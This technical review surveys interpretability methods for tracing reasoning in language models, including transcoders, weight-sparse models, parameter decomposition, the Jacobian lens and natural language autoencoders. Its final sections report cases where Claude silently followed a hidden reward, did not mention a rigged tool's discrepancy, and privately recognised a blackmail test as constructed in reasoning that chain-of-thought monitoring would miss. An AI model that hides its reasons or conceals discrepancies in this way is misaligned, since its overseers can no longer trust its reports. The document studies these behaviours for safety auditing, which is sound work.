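$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

One two-layer network computes the AND of two XORs. Its first layer computes the XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. The transcoder's first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The resulting graph has no step from the XORs to the AND, although cutting that connection in the real network breaks the network. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

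The training objective favours this shortcut because an active feature can write to more layers with little extra penalty. If it writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of only $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the tanh flattens even that increase. Real models show hints of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, separate transcoders suggested that the model continues a well-known software licence using general grammar plus some memorisation, while the cross-layer version suggested memorisation alone, and nobody knows which explanation is right.

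Possible remedies include penalising each layer's output separately and limiting how many layers a feature can write to. For now, comparing both kinds of transcoder is a useful check. The bias removes intermediate steps, so it can't easily explain why the Dallas graph contains one. But a direct route from question to answer in a cross-layer graph is only weak evidence that the model skipped the reasoning.

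Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely their graphs match the original model in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed both the original model and its replacement, the results were similar one layer later but diverged more in deeper layers. A long chain of reasoning in a graph is therefore less certain than any one of its steps.

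### Comparing features with simpler units

If learned features are the right units, researchers should find a model's variables more easily among them than among ordinary dimensions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested this with interchange interventions. For multiple-choice science questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then fetches its letter. For addition, the proposed algorithm has a variable for the carried 1. An intervention that puts the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

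The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama-3.1 8B that produced the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets. All methods operated on the residual stream.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer letter | Answer position | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by distributed alignment search | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Selected single dimensions | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 52 (64) |
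| Selected principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 47 (61) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 41 (60) |
| The whole vector | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (46) |

Sparse-autoencoder features did worse in every column than single dimensions of the residual stream, even though those dimensions have no special status in the architecture. This suggests that the dictionaries lost or scattered information that the model uses.

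The comparison favours methods that are given the variable to look for. Distributed alignment search uses the proposed variable to learn its directions, and even the selection of single dimensions relies on it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without a hypothesis, so it can reveal variables that nobody has proposed, as when Gurnee and colleagues used features to find the curve for character counts. Mueller and colleagues tested publicly available sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, so their result doesn't directly concern attribution graphs. Every method scored low on the carried 1, but this may be because Llama does not add by carrying.

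### "Reasoning features" that respond to wording

Several groups have looked for features of reasoning itself, usually by comparing written-out reasoning with other text and choosing the features whose activity differs most. But written-out reasoning has a recognisable style, so a feature that responds to phrases like "wait" or "let's break this down" would easily pass this test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes this more likely. With perpendicular feature directions, the best strength for a component of size $c$ under the penalty $\lambda$ is

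$$f = \max(c - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

Suppose reasoning produces one strong cue of size 1, such as a stock phrase, and a varied pattern spread over 100 directions at 0.1 each. The two have the same total energy, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and the varied pattern disappears. This example simplifies one decoding step and does not describe how a real dictionary trains.

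To test real features, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, though this range includes weak effects. In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect.

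The researchers examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a hypothesis about what the feature detects and two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to succeed. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

To pass, a feature had to respond to reasoning in general rather than to its typical phrases, and withstand a search designed to defeat it. Perhaps no single feature for such a broad concept could meet so strict a standard. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that some features may mix wording with reasoning. Their small steering test doesn't settle the matter either. Strengthening three of the features left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on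 a set of science questions, but steering strongly in almost any direction could have the same effect.

The Dallas result does not depend on reasoning features of this kind. "Texas" is a feature for a place, and the evidence for reasoning is how it connects Dallas to Austin. But the warning does apply to the search for an abstraction stage, because a supposed subtraction feature, like a probe, may only detect the verb. Ma and colleagues' insertion test would help catch this mistake, because a real subtraction feature should stay inactive when "eats" appears in a story that requires addition.

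## Models trained to be sparse, and methods that split up the weights

Tracing reasoning through transcoder features relies on a second network, which may skip steps that the original model takes. Two lines of research look for circuits in a model's weights instead. One trains new models with so few connections that people can follow them. The other splits a trained model's weight matrices into simple parts.

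### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each MLP neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

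Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training update. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because later updates still cover every entry. Training starts with all weights in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero shrinks over roughly the first half of training. They trained all of the models on Python code, and most of the models have eight layers.

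To look for circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Their nodes are very fine: single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single coordinates that a block reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, they pruned the model as follows:

1. Give every node $i$ a number $\tau_i$. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, replace its activation with its average over the training text.
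2. Leave the weights alone and adjust the $\tau_i$ to minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$, where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the price of a node.
3. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
4. Ablate only those nodes in the full model and check that it now fails.

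### Circuits small enough to draw

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark, and a later attention head uses the output of both.

| Part of the circuit | String opened with a double quote | String opened with a single quote |
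|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, "there is a quote here" | Positive | Positive |
| Neuron 2, "which kind" | Positive | Negative |
| Head's key, read from neuron 1 | Head attends to this token | Head attends to this token |
| Head's value, read from neuron 2 | Raises the double quote | Raises the single quote |

The head's query is nearly constant, so it always attends to opening quotes. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the rest of the network and the two neurons and the head's two channels.

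A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit can separate flat lists from nested ones. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model treat the list as nested. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting these new mistakes makes the explanation much more convincing than if it only reproduced correct answers.

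The circuit closest to multi-step reasoning tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, one attention head copies the name "current" to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type. The model therefore builds an intermediate record and looks it up later, but the task requires no calculation.

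### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (*dense*) model that predicted code equally well. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

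Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when zeros are scattered through the blocks. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train special models is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

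It is also unclear whether the approach would work for complicated behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's announcement of the work, asked how it would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce enormous circuits, and that some of it may have no simple description.

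### When pruning invents a circuit

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main result on English text. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the sensible one, which took about 10 nodes, but pruning had still found a mechanism for something the model does not do.

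Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned only on sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that used the second rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

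One cause is the factor that rescales the residual stream before the output. Pruning removes most of what the stream contains, so the rescaling amplifies what is left and turns a weak push towards the right token into a strong one. When Drori fixed the factor at its original value, the circuits grew much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori mostly replaced missing activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori also blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether a language model can explain single weights across all the training text, rather than starting from a task.

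### Bridges to dense models

An abstraction stage in a sparse model would be of limited interest if dense models worked differently. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers learn the same basic circuits. They point out that both kinds find the same tokens hard to predict, and the mistake they share on long lists is also consistent with this view. But two models can make the same predictions by different means, as Li and Webb's small transformer and Llama did. Arithmetic may be an especially poor task for comparing them, because dense models add using many neurons that each contribute a little, and sparse training discourages this.

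*Bridges* are an attempt to connect the two directly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one. Before every attention and MLP block, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations $h_i^{d}$ into sparse ones $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$ translates them back. Training makes both of these errors small, after adjusting for the size of the activations:

$$\|f_i(h_i^{d}) - h_i^{s}\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|g_i(h_i^{s}) - h_i^{d}\|^2.$$

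It also uses hybrid runs, which start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other. Their output has to match the dense model's.

The researchers then found the channel in a sparse model that encodes the quote type, changed it from double to single, and applied the change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, which made a line ending in `return True` look like one ending in `while True`, had a weaker effect.

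For word problems, researchers would look for a "subtract" channel in the sparse model and test whether an edit to it, translated to a dense model, makes that model answer 2 instead of 8. Success would show that the dense model uses a matching representation of the operation, but not that it arrives at the operation or applies it by the same steps. This test isn't possible yet because existing sparse models can handle only simple code or children's stories.

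### Splitting weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* leaves a trained dense model unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each part is a full set of weights for the model. APD uses gradients to estimate which parts matter for an input, keeps the top $k$, and trains them to reproduce the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three drawbacks: every part takes as much memory as the model, researchers have to guess $k$ in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to which parts matter.

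Their own method (SPD) splits each weight matrix into pieces of the simplest kind:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A small network learns to predict the piece's *causal importance* $g_c(x)$, which is 1 if the model needs the piece on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by

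$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c.$$

An important piece keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one gets a random strength. If $f(x \mid W)$ is the model's output and $W' = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$, the training objective for one matrix is, apart from an auxiliary term,

$$\Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c g_c(x)^p,$$

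where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $p$ are positive constants. The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The second makes the output survive the random weakening, and the third keeps the number of important pieces low.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows what this should find. Its weight matrix has one column per feature:

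$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

When only the first feature is active, the model needs only the first column, so weakening the other two does no harm. The matrix therefore splits naturally into its three columns, although it has only two rows.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested a version with five features in two dimensions. They allowed SPD 20 pieces, and it used five. Each piece pointed in exactly the same direction as one column and had, on average, 99% of that column's length. APD's pieces were about 10% too short.

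A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 simple functions, so each function is spread over several neurons. SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. It treated the weights leading out as a single block that the network always uses, whereas APD had split them into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen, but say they had not known beforehand which answer to expect. Two methods with nearly the same aims can divide the same network differently, even in a toy model.

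### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

Random weakening rarely produces the worst combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the strengths $m_c$ that do the most damage. They used this method, VPD, to decompose everything except the embedding and unembedding in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This gave about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token.

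The researchers also repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available. By a slightly different count, VPD used 6,500–7,000 pieces every time, whereas transcoders used nearly all of their dictionary, whatever its size. This suggests that VPD avoids feature splitting. Its pieces can also span several attention heads. One pair, a query piece and a key piece, makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, so the usual practice of studying heads one at a time would split up a single mechanism.

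With only the important pieces switched on, the copy predicts text only about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The adversary can also still make the two models' outputs diverge. The difference between them (KL divergence) was 0.8 after 20 steps of its search and 40 after 320.

### Six pieces or 150

The adversary greatly changes the size of a circuit. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the pieces for this prediction once with ordinary ablation and once with the adversary.

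| Pruning | Pieces | Probability of "her", other pieces off | Probability of "her", adversary sets the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces have a simple interpretation. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also work for "The lady lost". But they outperform the intact model only because everything that supports other continuations is turned off. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 pieces probably play a role, and did not try to understand the complete graph.

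Someone working on parameter decomposition commented under Drori's post that small circuits can mislead, because a search over a large graph can ablate important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, and so get almost any result with few nodes. The commenter recommends random or adversarial ablation instead. A neat two-stage circuit for word problems would need the same check.

The check can also be too strict, since an adversary can exploit random noise in weights that the model hardly uses. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to demand, but they suggest requiring enough to cover the ablations that people are likely to perform.

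### Pieces that every task uses

Some pieces matter on almost every token, including the query and key pieces for attending to recent tokens (97% and nearly 100% of tokens). Both appear in the circuit that closes an angle bracket in "< u , v >", because VPD counts a piece as part of a circuit if the model needs it on that input, whatever else the piece does. A piece that helps with apples, months and plain sums would therefore count as part of the circuit for word problems, even though Li and Subramani would measure its specificity as low.

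However, a piece of a circuit can be necessary without being a step in the reasoning. The bracket circuit also contains a piece in the last attention layer whose removal essentially destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think it only keeps the activations at their usual size. One could test for this difference by swapping a piece's output between an addition problem and a subtraction problem, such as 5 + 3 and 5 − 3. If the piece carries the operation, the swap should change the answer from 8 to 2. If it only sets the scale, the swap should change very little.

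The circuits also leave out the functions that connect their pieces. They record how strongly one piece influences another, but that isn't enough to calculate the model's answer. This omission matters most for the computation stage, where the question is how a model gets from 5 and 3 to 8.

### Towards models that can solve word problems

VPD's developers wrote in their release post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". A commenter on the post on the Alignment Forum doubted that transformers are sparse enough for such explanations, but thought small ones might be.

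In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply weight decomposition to the largest models so far. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, and one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They also ran VPD on the Gemma and Qwen matrices. To compare the methods, they gave a judge model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out, so guessing would score 20%. On Gemma and Qwen, pieces from VPD scored 20% and 22%, and pieces from their own method, ASPD, scored 62% and 57%. VPD's developers might have tuned it better than Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, who were testing it against their own method.

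ASPD gets these results by giving up some of the advantages of parameter decomposition. It ties each piece to a learned feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix. The pieces don't have to add up to the original weights or survive partial ablation. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. ASPD did recover pieces for known steps of the two-name IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which is a useful check of the method but not a new circuit. Removing one pair of these pieces from the weights suppressed the attention pattern of a head known to help rule out the repeated name.

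Llama-3 8B, the main model in Cheng and colleagues' study, has 224 matrices in its layers, so decomposing it fully would be a large increase in scale. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes a method that needs less computation. It finds only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large piece. They have tested it on toy models and small language models, including one from which they extracted the part that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages.

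Running such a decomposition on word problems could help determine whether a model computes both 5 + 3 and 5 − 3 and then selects one. VPD measures how strongly an input engages a piece separately from whether the output depends on that piece. If the model computes both results, an addition problem should strongly engage the pieces that compute the difference, even though removing them doesn't make the answer worse. If the model computes only the sum, the problem should barely engage those pieces.

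## Reading intermediate steps without tracing the circuit

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know that a model has inferred subtraction from a story, or detected that someone is testing it, not how it did so. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for reading such intermediate steps from the residual stream. The Jacobian lens lists words that the model is disposed to say, and natural language autoencoders write short descriptions. Neither method requires identifying the units that carry out the step or the connections between them.

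### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last, so it works only where the model already stores a concept in the form it uses for output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for what the later layers usually do to the stream. For each layer $\ell$, they proceed as follows:

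1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. At each token $t$, calculate how a tiny change to the stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final stream vector at that token and at every later token $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix, the *Jacobian*.
3. Average the matrices over all tokens and passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

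4. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's own rescaling (LN) and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a concept's effect depends on how the model is using it. The invented numbers below show how strongly a slight increase in the concept of a spider in the stream would promote three words in different contexts.

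| Context | "spider" | "8" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting its legs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Describing its home | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A Jacobian computed from the leg-counting context alone would decode the vector as "8", but the average over contexts decodes it as "spider" because the model might output that word in any of them.

The tuned lens also has a separate map for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer too early. In one example, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way up the network, while the Jacobian lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. On six kinds of problem with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found the step more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens. Its lead over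 the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and large for arithmetic with several operations.

### Intermediate steps in calculations

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens readout, 21 reaches the top about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the numbers affect the answer at the same depths.

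In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". This slightly resembles the two-stage pattern, but "arithmetic" only names the kind of task. Both prompts also state the operations, so these results don't show whether the lens would reveal an operation the model has to infer from a story.

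### Swapping one step for another

To find out whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchange two concepts. The lens assigns each token a vector, namely its row of $W_U J_\ell$. For "spider" and "ant", put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, and calculate

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde{c} - c),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amount of each vector in $h$, and $\tilde{c}$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", then $h'$ contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same.

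Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it answers 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. If the "spider" vector worked only because it happened to contain some of "8", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

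The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the stream over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a part that a combination of 25 lens vectors could express, and a remainder. The part that the lens could express typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but it had most of the effect on the answer:

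| What the researchers swapped, on 90 questions | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part that lens vectors can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens part held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by making later layers write the concept in the form the lens can read.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare this small set of representations to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, where information becomes available to many processes at once. If the comparison holds, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did. But across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked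 best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or it represents them in directions that the lens doesn't match. Either possibility limits what the lens can reveal about the computation stage.

### Steps that the lens does not show

A model can perform a step that doesn't appear in the readout. The line-breaking circuit described earlier depends on a count of the characters in the line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65.

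So the model can use a quantity in a routine process without putting it in the form that the lens reads. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need that form. They found that removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token hurt performance on GSM8K much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its reasoning. They suggest that the model doesn't need to hold the steps internally when it can write them down.

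The lens also shows only concepts named by a single token, and it shows them as an unordered list. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal how the model relates the three.

### Replications and the J++ lens

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher. The reviewer is convinced that models keep intermediate variables in a shared form, and says a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B confirmed the paper's core claims. Tests on multilingual prompts and misspelt words succeeded, but tests on arithmetic and rhyme failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those swaps are poor evidence that Qwen goes through the intermediate step. The reviewer suspects that the two-step questions were too easy, and that the arithmetic and rhyme tests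 failed because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

*J Lens A Failed Replication on GPT 2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers on one measure, even when the Jacobian lens was averaged over 150 text sequences. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer far down its list until the last of these layers. This result is unsurprising, because Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found it worse than the logit lens at predicting a model's output. But in GPT-2 it also lost on a task where, in theory, it should have done better. The best evidence for the Jacobian lens therefore comes from much larger models, mainly Claude.

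Some of the noise comes from the averaging, which gives every token the same weight. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a Jacobian $J_{\ell,k}$ for each cluster $k$. It then combines them with learned weights $w_k$:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_k w_k\,J_{\ell,k}.$$

In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and uses a change from another variant, the R-lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* explains that the R-lens computes its gradients with RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons, and that this gives cleaner readouts in early layers.

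Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds known intermediate steps more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. That comparison tests how well the lens reads the stream, while swaps like the one between "spider" and "ant" test whether the model uses those steps.

### Describing activations in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around the limit of single tokens by training two language models. Both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training has two phases:

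1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many passages of text. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this phase, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
2. The verbaliser describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make $\|h - R(z)\|^2$ small. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

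After the first phase, the reconstructions capture 30–40% of the variance in the activations. By the end, they capture 60–80%.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code.

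Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentions. Its claims are more accurate about general themes than about specifics, and are more likely to be true when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's internal reasoning. The verbaliser may also infer something that the original model has not, as a powerful probe can.

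One way to test a description is to edit it. The researchers give the reconstructor both the original and the edited version, take the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations it produces, and change the model's stream to

$$h + \alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the stream had a weaker effect. The edit didn't simply promote a word that the model then repeated, so this is fairly good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

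Descriptions and circuits can also complement each other. In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

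### What produced the step and what uses it

The reviewer of the Jacobian lens says that it finds a model's variables but shouldn't be expected to reveal much about how the model computes them. For the two-stage pattern, these methods can establish the order of the steps and, with interventions, that the model uses them, but they do not identify a circuit.

If the lens showed "subtract" in a middle layer for "Sam has 5 apples and eats 3", and swapping it for "add" changed the answer from 2 to 8, both results would still fit any of the three mechanisms considered earlier. That includes the one in which the model computes both the sum and the difference and then selects one.

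Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in the middle layers, MLP blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads copy them from one token to another. When the researchers inserted a concept into the stream and asked the model whether it noticed anything, it named the concept in 54% of trials. When they removed the top 1% of these attention heads, the figure fell to 9%. These results are general evidence of how such concepts travel, but they don't identify which units compute or use a particular one. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to take this form.

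The reviewer found a possible exception in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. After ambiguous sentences, the lens often shows tokens that mean "what does this mean". When the reviewer and two colleagues steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns less often. The lens may sometimes show which process a model is about to run, though the reviewer calls the result preliminary.

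### Putting practical uses first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail.

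In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to help with safety problems in today's models. He had already doubted the older aim. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He considers models too messy to understand well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

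Reading a model's intermediate steps can help even when no one has traced the circuit. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one safety test, the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer but declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an autoencoder's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Someone who monitored only the chain of thought would have missed this. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens expects larger models to do more within a single pass, and doubts that monitoring the chain of thought will work forever.

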